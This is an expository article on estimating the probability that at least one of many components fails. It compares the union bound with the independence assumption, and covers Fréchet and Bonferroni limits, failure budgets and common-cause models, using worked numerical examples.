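# Estimating the probability that at least one of many components fails: the union bound and the independence assumption

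## The question and the facts needed to answer it

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Engineers, statisticians and computer scientists use it to estimate how likely a system is to fail when the failure of any one part causes the whole system to fail. A rocket launch has this structure, as does an argument whose conclusion stands only if every premise is true. The usual alternative is to assume that the parts fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chances of the others, then multiply together each part's probability of working and subtract the result from 1. The two methods often give nearly the same number. As estimates, both can be far too high when the parts tend to fail together.

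A machine has 100 components, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing during a run, and the machine fails if any component does. How likely is the machine to fail? Adding the component probabilities gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Assuming that the components fail independently gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.0952. The true probability could also be 0.001, a hundredth of the sum, and the facts given so far are not enough to determine which value is correct.

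### Events and joint failures

An event is something that either happens or does not on a given occasion. Here the events are failures, and a component is any part, step or premise whose failure counts as one event. The individual failure probability of component i, written p_i, is the probability that it fails, regardless of whether the others do. A pump tested alone on a cool bench may fail less often than the same pump bolted next to a hot engine. If the pump runs next to the engine, p_i is its failure rate there, averaged over good and bad runs.

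Suppose a pump and a valve each fail in 10 runs out of 100, so that p_1 = p_2 = 0.1, and that in 4 of those runs both fail. The runs in which both fail form the intersection of the two events, and its probability, 0.04, is the joint failure probability. The runs in which at least one fails form the union. There are 16 of them rather than 20, because 10 + 10 counts the 4 shared runs twice. In symbols, with p_12 for the joint failure probability,

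P(at least one fails) = p_1 + p_2 − p_12.

Two failures are independent if the joint failure probability equals the product of the individual ones. For the pump and the valve that would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one run in 100. With 4 joint failures the dependence is positive. The valve fails in 4 of the 10 runs in which the pump fails, so its failure probability is 0.4 when the pump fails, compared with 0.1 overall. A shared power supply could cause this. The dependence is negative if the joint failure probability is below the product, for example because a pump failure stops the line before the valve comes under load.

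| Pump and valve, each failing in 10 runs of 100 | Runs in which both fail | Runs in which at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always fail together | 10 | 10 |
| Positive dependence | 4 | 16 |
| Independence | 1 | 19 |
| Never fail together | 0 | 20 |

Events that never happen together are mutually exclusive. If pump failure and valve failure are mutually exclusive, then a failed pump means the valve has not failed. Mutual exclusivity is therefore close to the opposite of independence, though people sometimes confuse the two.

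Fréchet (1940), in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités*, worked through a pair of events with a shared cause. Suppose one component fails if D or F_1 happens, and a second fails if D or F_2 happens. D could be a power cut, and F_1 and F_2 could be faults in the individual components. D has probability 1/4, F_1 and F_2 each have probability 1/24, and no two of the three ever happen together. Each component then fails with probability 7/24, and both fail with probability 1/4, about three times the 0.085 that independence would give. The probability that at least one fails is 1/3, while assuming independence gives almost 1/2.

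Fréchet pointed out that no two independent events, whatever their individual probabilities, can produce this distribution of zero, one and two failures. So an analyst who has wrongly assumed independence here cannot correct the model by adjusting the two individual probabilities.

Fréchet called the independence assumption "si commode mais si étroite" (so convenient but so narrow), and reliability engineers still rely on it. In *Errors due to departure from independence in multivariate Weibull distributions*, Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2024) attribute its popularity to easier mathematics, and add that the lifetimes of real components are very much interdependent. The assumption is also much stronger than it looks. With 100 components, it requires the product rule to hold for every pair, every triple and every larger group, which is about 10^30 separate equations that nobody checks.

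### Series and redundant systems

A series system, such as the machine with 100 components, fails if any one of its components fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system works is the product of the components' probabilities of working. *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems* (2014) gives this formula. The product is lower than the probability that even the least reliable component works. A redundant system fails only if all its components, or some stated number of them, fail. An airliner that can fly on either of two engines is redundant with respect to engine failure.

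The difference is large even for identical parts. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in steps. An agent succeeds on a task if it meets its specification and fails otherwise. In one example, three agents each succeed with probability 0.61, and the group succeeds if at least two of them do. If the agents succeed or fail independently, the group succeeds with probability 0.66. That probability would be 0.23 if the task needed all three agents to succeed and 0.94 if it needed only one.

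Positive dependence also makes a series system safer, and a redundant one more dangerous, than the independence calculation suggests. In the table above, going from independence to positive dependence cuts the runs with at least one failure from 19 to 16 and raises the runs with two failures from 1 to 4. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the general result for two components. Whether assuming independence is conservative therefore depends on the kind of system.

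Whether one failed component is enough to make a system fail can depend on how failure is defined, as well as on the hardware. Two smoke detectors in a hallway are redundant as protection against a missed fire, since both must stay silent for the fire to go unnoticed. For false alarms they are a series system, because either one can empty the building by mistake. Failure therefore has to be defined first. In the example of 100 components, failure means that at least one component fails.

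### How much the individual probabilities leave open

Suppose a machine with 100 components runs 100,000 times, each component fails in exactly 100 of those runs, and the machine fails whenever any component does. If all the components fail in the same 100 runs, the machine's failure probability is 0.001. This could happen if the only cause of failure is a power surge that destroys every component at once. If no two components ever fail in the same run, the machine fails in 100 × 100 = 10,000 runs, a probability of 0.1. If the components fail independently, it fails in about 9,521 runs, a probability of 0.0952. An inspector couldn't distinguish these three cases by checking each component's failure record separately, because every component fails 100 times in all of them.

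Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, draws such arrangements as bars laid over a line of length 1. Each event gets a bar whose length is its probability, and the bars may lie anywhere and overlap. The probability of at least one failure is the length of line the bars cover. The hundred bars cover 0.001 of the line if they are stacked in one place and 0.1 if they are laid end to end. As the bars slide gradually from the first position to the second, the covered length passes through every value in between, so every probability from 0.001 to 0.1 is possible. If the components fail in ten blocks of ten, with each block failing as a unit and no two blocks failing together, the probability is 0.01.

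The individual failure probabilities leave much undetermined because there are more unknowns than equations. Two components have four possible outcomes: neither fails, only the first fails, only the second fails, or both fail. The four probabilities must add up to 1, and knowing p_1 and p_2 gives two more equations. The probability that both fail provides the fourth. A hundred components have 2^100 possible outcomes, but the individual failure probabilities and the requirement that the outcome probabilities add up to 1 give only 101 equations.

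The general range for n components is

largest p_i ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

The lower limit holds because the system fails whenever its least reliable component fails. The upper limit is the union bound. In the picture, it holds because the bars cannot cover more of the line than their total length. Neither limit can be improved without more information. Salako proves this by constructing, for any list of individual probabilities, arrangements that reach each limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues state the same result for the probability that everything works.

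The usefulness of the range depends on the individual failure probabilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a discouraging example with four components that each work with probability 0.75. The failure probabilities are 0.25 each and add up to exactly 1, so the probability of at least one failure may be anything from 0.25 to 1. It would be 0.68 if the failures were independent, but without that assumption the guaranteed reliability of the system is zero. But if one component fails with probability 0.01 and 99 others with probability 0.00001 each, the range runs only from 0.01 to 0.01099. One component accounts for most of the risk, so it hardly matters how the failures depend on one another. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower is greatest when all n components are equally likely to fail and their failure probabilities add up to no more than 1. The upper limit is then n times the lower,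 as it is for the machine with 100 equally reliable components.

Assuming independence gives that machine a failure probability of 0.0952, which is near the top of the possible range. The true probability can be at most 0.0048 higher but as much as 0.0942 lower. Whether that uncertainty matters depends on the decision. A buyer who will accept any failure probability up to 0.1 needs no information about dependence, because the sum of the individual probabilities already meets that requirement. If the buyer's limit is 0.05, the individual probabilities aren't enough to determine whether the machine qualifies.

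### From Boole to Bonferroni

The mathematician George Boole worked out limits of this kind in his 1854 book on logic and probability by reasoning about counts. If 70 men in a company of 100 have coats and 60 have waistcoats, at least 30 must have both. Boole credited the underlying rule to his contemporary Augustus De Morgan. In the same example, 30 men have no coat and 40 have no waistcoat, so at most 70 lack a coat, a waistcoat or both, which is the union bound for two events.

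Boole also considered an event that can happen only through one or more of several causes. He found that its probability lies between the largest of the causes' separate contributions and their sum. His general method then chose a single value within these limits. When each cause is certain to produce the event, that value is the estimate obtained by assuming the causes are independent.

The inequality then attracted little notice until 1917, when the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who was working as an actuary, found two uses for it. Heath and Seneta's encyclopedia entry, *Boole, George*, describes it as "forgotten" by then. One use was in a proof of the strong law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of more and more independent trials converges to its expected value with probability one. Cantelli had to bound the probability that any of the later averages strays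 too far from that value. Successive averages share almost all their data, so they are heavily dependent even though the trials are not, and he could not multiply probabilities as if the averages were independent. *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War* (Regazzini, 2005) recounts that he instead added up bounds for the separate averages. He needed bounds tight enough to keep the infinite sum finite, and pointed out that the standard ones of the day were too loose.

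Cantelli's other use was effectively a series system. An insurance company starts with some capital and fails if its accumulated losses exceed that capital at the end of any year. The accumulated result at year ten includes the result at year nine, so these failures are also dependent. According to Regazzini, Cantelli used what he called Boole's theorem to get a lower bound on the probability that the capital suffices in every year.

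Cantelli's proof was the subject of a priority dispute at the 1928 congress of mathematicians in Bologna. Seneta, in *On the history of the Strong Law of Large Numbers* (1992), thinks it very likely that the publicity led others to ask which bounds are the best possible. Fréchet derived these bounds explicitly in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935), and they now often carry his name. A year later Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published a sequence of alternating upper and lower bounds on the true probability, which use the joint probabilities of pairs, triples and larger groups. Bonferroni credited the first of them to Boole. Statisticians nevertheless speak of the Bonferroni adjustment when they run 20 tests at an error rate of 0.0025 each to keep the overall rate below 0.05, and Heath and Seneta suspect they use Bonferroni's name because it sounds better.

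*Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) gives bounds that are often sharper than Bonferroni's. They use the joint probability of each group of events, while Bonferroni's use only the sums of those probabilities.

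## Adding the failure probabilities and checking that the sum is close

### The sum is an expected number of failures

Suppose a log of the 100,000 runs of the machine with 100 components had one entry for each component failure. The log would have 10,000 entries, 100 for each component. Every failed run produces at least one entry, so at most 10,000 runs can have failed, and the machine's failure probability is at most 0.1. This proves the union bound for the machine, however the failures are spread across the runs.

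The general proof replaces the log with an expected value, meaning a long-run average. Let I_i equal 1 in a run where component i fails and 0 in any other run, and let T = I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n, the number of components that fail. The average of I_i is p_i. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the expected number of failures is

S = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

T is at least 1 in every run where something fails and 0 in the rest, so its average can't be smaller than the fraction of runs where something fails. Adding the averages doesn't require independence. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor illustrates this with n fair coins glued together, some face up and some face down. The number of heads still averages n/2.

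The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *How to upper-bound the probability of something bad*, calls the union bound a "close cousin" of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can reach a given multiple of its average. For example, it can reach ten times its average at most a tenth of the time. The union bound is in fact Markov's inequality applied to the number of failures. If a machine averages 0.1 failures per run, one failure is ten times the average, so at most a tenth of the runs can have any. Aaronson recommends trying these two inequalities right after checking whether the trivial upper limit of 1 is good enough, and estimates that about half the time nothing more is needed.

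Adding failure probabilities doesn't require the failures to be independent, so the result of one sum can be used in another. The professor in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture supposes that a nuclear reactor could melt down from any of 100 causes, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that the reactor melts down is then at most 1 in 10,000. With 100 such reactors, the probability that at least one melts down is at most 1 in 100, even if they share a design flaw. In the lecture, a panel of experts lists the causes, so the limit doesn't cover any cause they fail to think of.

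Cryptographers likewise define a set of "bad" events, as MIT's *useful facts* explains, and add up their probabilities. Suppose an attacker makes 2^40 (about a trillion) guesses at a key, and each guess is right with probability 2^−128. The attack succeeds with probability at most 2^−88, however the guesses depend on one another.

### How many times too large the sum is

Runs in which nothing fails add nothing to the expected number of failures. All of S therefore comes from the failed runs, which gives an exact identity:

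S = P(at least one fails) × (average number of failures in the runs where something fails).

The second factor is how many times too large the sum is. In 100 runs, the pump and the valve each fail 10 times, and both fail in 4 of the runs. That makes 20 failures in 16 failed runs, an average of 1.25 per failed run. Dividing the sum, 0.2, by 1.25 gives the correct probability, 0.16. For the machine with 100 components, the factor can be anything from 1 to 100.

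| How the 100 components fail, over 100,000 runs | Component failures | Failed runs | Average failures per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two in the same run | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Independently | 10,000 | 9,521 | 1.05 |
| In ten blocks of ten | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All in the same runs | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

With this identity, a mechanic whose repair records show an average of 2.5 broken parts per breakdown can divide the sum by 2.5 to estimate the probability of a breakdown. By definition, each p_i must include the cases where the part breaks because another part broke first. Bench tests of single parts leave out this secondary damage, so dividing a sum of bench-test probabilities by 2.5 corrects for failures that were never in the sum.

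The proof in vinodnathan's *Lecture 23* also shows how far the sum exceeds the true probability. It writes the expected number of failures as P(T ≥ 1) + P(T ≥ 2) + P(T ≥ 3) + … and drops every term after the first. The dropped terms add up to exactly this excess. For the pump and the valve, the excess is 0.04, the probability that both fail. The sum is exact only if no two components ever fail together.

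### Correcting the sum with joint failures

Inclusion–exclusion is a formula that turns the sum into the exact probability by using joint failure probabilities. Write S_2 for the sum of the joint failure probabilities of all pairs of components, S_3 for the same sum over all triples, and so on. Then

P(at least one fails) = S − S_2 + S_3 − S_4 + …,

with the signs alternating until the last term, the probability that all n components fail.

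The formula works because it counts each failed run exactly once. A run with three failures counts three times in S, once for each failed component. It contains three pairs, so subtracting S_2 brings its count down to zero, and adding S_3 brings it back to one. The table shows this calculation for runs with up to four failures.

| Failures in the run | Count after S | After subtracting S_2 | After adding S_3 | After subtracting S_4 |
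|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

No count is below 1 after the first or third step, and none is above 1 after the second or fourth. This holds for any number of failures. In a run with k failures, the count after m steps is 1 plus the number of ways to choose m things from k − 1 if m is odd, and 1 minus that number if m is even. Stopping after an odd number of terms therefore gives an upper limit on the true probability, and stopping after an even number gives a lower limit. These are Bonferroni's limits, and the first two together say that

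S − S_2 ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ S.

The machine with 100 components has 4,950 pairs of components. If the components fail independently, each pair has a joint failure probability of 0.000001, so S_2 is 0.00495 and the machine's failure probability lies between 0.09505 and 0.1. Adding the joint failure probabilities of the 161,700 triples lowers the upper limit to 0.09521, which matches the exact answer to four significant figures.

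The limits are more useful when failures depend on one another in a known way. *The Union Bound and Extension* includes an example about whether any node has no links in a random network where each pair of nodes is linked with probability p, independently of the other pairs. With 100 radios as the nodes and p = 0.07, a given radio is cut off if all 99 of its possible links are missing. This has probability 0.93^99, or about 0.00076, so S is 0.0758. These failures aren't independent, because any two radios share a possible link. For two given radios to be cut off, 197 links must be missing, so S_2, the sum over all 4,950 pairs, is 0.0031. The probability that at least one radio is cut off is therefore between 0.0728 and 0.0758. For most purposes that range is narrow enough that the other 98 terms of the formula aren't needed.

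With larger probabilities, the limits converge slowly. *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events* (Ursini and Martins, 2017) uses 100 independent devices as its test case. When each fails with probability 0.01, the error is 58% after one term, 20% after two, 5% after three and 1% after four. When each fails with probability 0.1, the error takes 26 terms to fall to 0.15%. The first three results in that second case are 10, −39.5 and 122.2, which are impossible as probabilities, and the ninth term is about 1,900.

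The inclusion-exclusion series is needed only when failures are dependent, since 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the answer for independent ones. But for dependent failures, the terms after S_2 require data that hardly anyone has. With 100 components, the fourth term alone requires 3.9 million joint failure probabilities. Analysts who go beyond the sum of the individual failure probabilities usually stop at pairs.

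### How close the sum is when failures are independent

If the failures are independent, S alone nearly determines the probability that at least one component fails. The probability that nothing fails is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), where e is about 2.718, so this product is at most e^(−S). The probability of at least one failure therefore lies between 1 − e^(−S) and S.

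| Sum S | 1 − e^(−S) | The sum is too high by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.865 | 131% |

For small S, the percentage is about half of S, because the overlap comes almost entirely from pairs, and with independent failures S_2 can't exceed S²/2.

For a given sum S, the number of components hardly affects the error. Ten components with failure probabilities of 0.01 and a thousand with 0.0001 both have a sum of 0.1, which is 4.6% too high for the ten and 5.1% too high for the thousand. The sum is slightly more accurate when the components' failure probabilities differ. Ursini and Martins calculate that at least one of two devices fails with probability 0.37 if their failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, and 0.36 if both are 0.2, although the sum is 0.4 in both cases. The percentages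 in the table are therefore the worst case, which a system approaches when it has many equally reliable components.

Once S is well above 1, independence makes failure almost certain. The professor in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls this Murphy's law. His example has 1,000 possible causes of a meltdown, each with probability 1 in 100, so the expected number that occur is 10. If the causes are independent, the chance that none occurs is less than 1 in 22,000, but if they always occur together, the chance of a meltdown is only 1 in 100. The sum of 10 is the correct expected number in both cases, though it is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

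### The rule that each probability should be below 0.1

Engineers often judge how accurate the sum is by the size of the individual probabilities. In the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA guide to calculating how likely a system is to fail, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write that the sum is accurate for two independent events if each has a probability below about 0.1. Even at 0.1 each, the sum is 0.2 and the true probability is 0.19, so the sum is only 5% too high.

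An appendix to the handbook extends the rule to any number of events, so that the sum should be within about ten percent of the true probability whenever each event has a probability below 0.1. This is wrong. Three independent components at 0.1 have a sum of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.271, an 11% error. A hundred independent components at 0.01 are well within the rule's limit, but their sum is 1.0 and the true probability is 0.634. A hundred components at 0.09 also satisfy the rule, but their sum is 9, which is impossible for a probability.

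To keep the error within ten percent, a system can have about 20 independent components with a failure probability of 0.01 each, or just under 200 with 0.001 each. S is about 0.2 in both cases, so the threshold should apply to the sum. It does elsewhere in the handbook, where Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss how to calculate a system's failure probability. They tell readers to use a more accurate method if the sum is above 0.1, and warn that software often just adds the probabilities. The sum there is over the probabilities of minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic failures that together make the system fail.

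The handbook also uses the approximation for a single component over time. A component that fails at a constant rate λ per hour fails within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which Stamatelatos and colleagues simplify to λt when λt is below 0.1. This amounts to treating each hour as a component and adding the hourly failure probabilities. Here the threshold correctly applies to the sum, which is λt.

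The handbook's sample data for the Space Shuttle include a burst disk, a small pressure seal, with an external leakage rate of 0.0000255 per hour. For a mission of 217.5 hours, the handbook multiplies the rate by the hours and lists the probability of a leak as 0.0055463. The exact formula gives 0.00553. Each disk's leak probability is far below 0.1, but with 36 such parts the sum S would be 0.2 and the error 10%.

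In practice that error may not matter much, because the inputs have larger errors. The handbook gives the leakage rate an error factor of 15. By the usual convention, this means the analysts are 90% confident that the true rate is between one fifteenth of their median estimate and 15 times it. An analyst with inputs this uncertain gains little by replacing the sum with a more exact formula for independent failures. Dependence between failures can matter more, because it can make the sum wrong by a factor as large as the number of components.

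### Small sums that are still far too high

The handbook's appendix states its rule without requiring independence, and describes the true probability as "slightly lower" than the sum. But the sum can be twice the true probability, even for two components that easily meet the rule's conditions. If each fails with probability 0.05 and they always fail together, the sum is 0.1 and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.05.

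If the failures all happen together, making their probabilities smaller doesn't reduce the factor by which the sum is too high. Suppose a single earthquake triggers all 100 causes in the reactor example, and none of them ever occurs otherwise. The sum is still 1 in 10,000, but the probability of a meltdown is 1 in a million. The sum is 100 times too high, as it is for the machine whose components all fail together with probability 0.001, even though S is a thousand times smaller here.

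If components fail independently, each with probability p, any two of them both fail with probability p². Cutting p to a tenth therefore cuts the overlap to a hundredth, so the overlap becomes negligible next to the sum as p shrinks. If a common cause can make components fail together, the probability that two both fail may shrink only in proportion to p, and the overlap then stays the same fraction of the sum however reliable the components become.

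Using the sum as an estimate therefore requires some knowledge of joint failures, even when the individual probabilities and their sum are small. Knowing that S_2 is small compared with S is enough, because the true probability is at least S − S_2. If S_2 is 5% of S, the sum is at most 5.3% too high, however the failures depend on one another.

You can estimate this from a log of component failures by picking entries at random and counting the other components that failed in the same run. The average count is 2 × S_2 / S. For the machine with 100 independent components it is 0.099, so about one failed component in ten failed in the same run as another. If the average is 1 or more, S − S_2 is at most half of S, and the sum may be far too high.

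Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend the same kind of check, in which the analyst includes the intersections of all pairs and compares the results. The check is reliable only if the joint probabilities are accurate. If an analyst gets them by multiplying individual probabilities, S_2 is at most S²/2, so the check succeeds whenever S is small, even for the machine whose components all fail together.

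With the correct joint probabilities, that machine has S_2 = 4,950 × 0.001 = 4.95, so the lower limit is 0.1 − 4.95 = −4.85. This is useless as a limit, since no probability is below zero, but it is a clear warning not to trust the sum. Better upper limits that use pairs can bring the estimate itself down.

### Dividing a failure budget

Designers often fix the largest acceptable failure probability for the whole system, δ, and ask how reliable each of n components must be. By the union bound, it is enough for each to fail with probability at most δ/n, because the sum is then at most δ. If the failures are independent, each component may fail with probability up to 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), which is slightly more than δ/n. Statisticians use the same two formulas when they run several tests, and call the first the Bonferroni correction and the second the Šidák correction.

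| Budget δ for 100 components | Share δ/n | Share if failures are independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001005 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.000513 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001053 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0069 | 38% |

Phillips (2012), in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications*, makes this comparison for δ = 0.01 and finds it "perhaps amazing" that such a crude bound comes so close. The bound is close because the sum exceeds the true probability only by the amount it counts more than once. For independent failures this is at most about δ²/2, or 0.00005 when δ = 0.01. Assuming independence therefore raises each component's allowed failure probability by only half a percent of its value, which is too little to justify an assumption that may be false.

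Phillips adds that only strong negative dependence would allow a dramatic improvement on δ/n, but it is strong positive dependence that would. If failures exclude one another, the sum counts no run twice, so it equals the true probability and δ/n is exactly the right share for each component. Positive dependence makes the true probability less than δ, so each component could be allowed more than δ/n. If all the components fail together, each could have a failure probability of δ.

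Dividing a failure budget by a large number often requires only a moderately larger sample. In one of Phillips's examples, a store uses a random sample to estimate what share of its customers fits a certain profile. The probability that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²k), where k is the sample size. With an allowed error of 0.05 and a budget of 0.01, the store needs 1,060 customers to estimate one profile. For 1,000 profiles, each estimate gets a budget of only 0.00001, and the store needs 2,442 customers. The sample grows only 2.3 times for a thousand times as many profiles because the bound on each estimate's failure probability falls exponentially with sample size. The estimates are dependent because they all come from the same sample, but dividing the budget is still valid.

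The individual failure probabilities don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to δ. Suppose the machine with 100 components has a budget of δ = 0.1 and the best pump on the market fails with probability 0.05. Equal shares of 0.001 would rule the pump out. The designer can instead give it half the budget and divide the other half among the remaining 99 components, at about 0.0005 each.

Unequal shares can also save money. Suppose that halving a pump's failure probability always costs $3,000, halving a valve's always costs $1,000, and the two share a failure budget of 0.01. The cheapest division is proportional to those costs, with 0.0075 for the pump and 0.0025 for the valve. Compared with an equal division of 0.005 each, it saves about $1,750 on the pump and adds $1,000 to the cost of the valve. It is the cheapest because a small increase in either part's share would save the same amount,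 so moving some of the budget from one part to the other would save nothing.

If the failures are independent, a component with a fraction w of the total failure budget δ can have a failure probability of up to 1 − (1 − δ)^w. The pump, with half of a 0.1 budget, could then have a failure probability of up to 0.0513 instead of 0.05.

Aircraft certification divides an overall accident target equally among possible failure conditions. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, traces the one-in-a-billion figure to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours. If a tenth of them were due to aircraft systems, systems caused about four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target became less than one per 10 million hours. Dividing 1 in 10 million by an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident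 gives 1 in a billion per hour for each.

With a budget this small, assuming independence would raise each share by about one part in 20 million. The assumed number of failure conditions matters far more. An aircraft with 150 failure conditions could meet the standard for each and still exceed the original target by 50%.

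## When assuming independence overestimates the risk

### The error for two components is their covariance

For two components, the independence estimate 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) multiplies out to p_1 + p_2 − p_1p_2. The true probability of at least one failure is p_1 + p_2 − p_12. Subtracting the truth from the estimate leaves

independence estimate − P(at least one fails) = p_12 − p_1p_2.

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two failures, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. For the pump and the valve, the covariance is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is the gap between the independence estimate of 0.19 and the true probability of 0.16.

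Covariances of rare failures are very small, so analysts usually report the correlation, which is the covariance divided by √(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)). For the pump and the valve it is 0.03/0.09, or one third. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, writes the identity in terms of the correlation and applies it to two steps of an AI system that each fail with probability 0.05 and have a correlation of 0.298. The independence estimate is 0.0975, and the true probability is about 0.083, which is 15% lower.

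With more components, the error is a weighted sum of covariances, as Bhardwaj and colleagues prove. Let h_i equal 1 if component i works and 0 if it fails. For three components the error is

Cov(h_1, h_2h_3) + (1 − p_1) × Cov(h_2, h_3).

The product h_2h_3 equals 1 only when components 2 and 3 both work. The error therefore depends on how component 1 behaves when the other two work, and data on pairs of components don't determine that.

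### A bad condition that affects every component

Suppose the machine with 100 components overheats in 1 run out of 100. In an overheated run each component fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and in a normal run nothing fails. Across all runs, each component then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before.

The machine can fail only if it overheats, so its failure probability is at most 0.01. An overheated run almost always ends in failure, because all 100 components survive it with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

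0.01 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 0.010.

The independence estimate is 0.0952 and the sum is 0.1, so both are nearly ten times too high. In 100,000 runs there are still about 10,000 component failures, but they all occur in about 1,000 overheated runs, an average of about ten per run.

The correlation between any two of these failures is only about 0.1, which would hardly matter for two components. With 100 components, it changes the probability that at least one fails by a factor of almost ten.

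The size of the error depends on how the bad condition works. In every row of the table, each component has an individual failure probability of 0.001.

| Probability of the bad condition | Each component's failure probability during it | P(at least one fails) | Independence estimate is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0952 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0634 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 9.5 |
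| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 95 |

When a shared condition causes only one failure on average, as in the second row, assuming independence overestimates the risk only slightly. The overestimate becomes large when the condition typically breaks many components at once.

Nuclear safety analysts have used a model of this kind for decades. Atwood's *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (1980) describes Vesely's version, in which random shocks hit all the components and each then fails with the same probability. Components can also fail without a shock, and these failures limit the overestimate. Suppose each of the 100 components fails by itself with probability 0.0005, while a shock with probability 0.005 makes each fail with probability 0.1. The individual failure probability is again almost exactly 0.001, but the machine now fails with probability 0.054. Even without shocks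 it would fail with probability 0.049, so the independence estimate of 0.0952 is less than twice the true probability, however severe the shocks are.

### A failure rate that the components share

Heat, humidity and the quality of a production batch vary continuously, and the failure probability of the components can vary with them. Let R be the failure probability that all n components share in a given run, and suppose that they fail independently once R is fixed. Each component's overall failure probability p is the average of R. In a run with R = r, all the components work with probability (1 − r)^n. The independence estimate replaces r with the average p, which gives (1 − p)^n.

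That replacement always makes the machine look worse, by Jensen's inequality: the average of an upward-curving function is at least the function's value at the average. The proof here takes two lines. The curve (1 − r)^n bends upward, so it never drops below its tangent at r = p:

(1 − r)^n ≥ (1 − p)^n − n(1 − p)^(n−1)(r − p).

The difference r − p averages to zero, so averaging both sides over R gives E[(1 − R)^n] ≥ (1 − p)^n, where E stands for the average. The left side is the true probability that everything works, and the right side is the probability calculated by assuming independence. For two or more components, they are equal only if R never varies.

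Moderate variation in R makes little difference. If R is 0 in half the runs and 0.002 in the other half, the machine with 100 components fails with probability 0.0907, compared with 0.0952 under independence. The covariance of any two failures equals the variance of R, which is only 0.000001 here and 99 times larger in the overheating example.

The proof also covers a failure rate that is fixed but unknown. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a new type of component fails with probability 0.0001, and thinks the probability is otherwise 0.0091. The average is 0.001, for which the independence formula again gives 0.0952. Averaging the machine's failure probability over the two cases gives 0.069. Even if the components don't physically affect one another, seeing one fail would raise the engineer's confidence in the higher rate from 10% to 91%, and so raise the estimated risk for the other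 99.

The components don't have to be identical for independence to overestimate the risk, provided the same conditions are bad for all of them. Lindley and Singpurwalla, in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, model a shared environment in which harsh conditions encourage early failure of every component. A shared cause doesn't guarantee an overestimate by itself, because conditions that are bad for one component may be harmless to another. For example, a seal might fail with probability 0.2 on cold days and a battery with probability 0.2 on hot days, with neither failing otherwise. If half the days are cold and half are hot, each part fails with probability 0.1, but they never fail together. The probability of at least one failure is then 0.2, slightly more than the 0.19 that independence gives.

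### Conditions that guarantee an overestimate

The probability that everything works can always be written as a chain:

P(1 works) × P(2 works, given that 1 does) × P(3 works, given that 1 and 2 do) × …

Li uses this to derive a condition for overestimation. If each component's probability of failing, given that all the earlier ones worked, is at most its p_i, then each factor is at least 1 − p_i, and the independence estimate is at least as high as the true probability of a failure. The condition suits a process whose steps happen in order, because an engineer can ask whether success so far makes the next step riskier, as it would if a pump that kept running put more strain on a valve.

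Checking 99 such conditional probabilities for the machine with 100 components would take more data than most analysts have. A property called association can replace the data with knowledge of how failures come about. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, introduced it at Boeing. Random variables T_1, …, T_n are associated if

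Cov(f(T_1, …, T_n), g(T_1, …, T_n)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the variables increases. For failures, f and g can be any two scores of how badly a run went, such as the repair bill and the number of broken components, as long as an extra failure never lowers either. According to *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), the published development of the idea, it is enough to check scores that take only two values.

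Association makes the independence estimate conservative, meaning that it is never below the true risk. "Component 1 works" and "all the other components work" are both events that an extra failure can only spoil, so under association their covariance isn't negative. Hence

P(all n work) ≥ P(1 works) × P(the other n − 1 work).

Applying the same step to the remaining components, one at a time, gives the full product.

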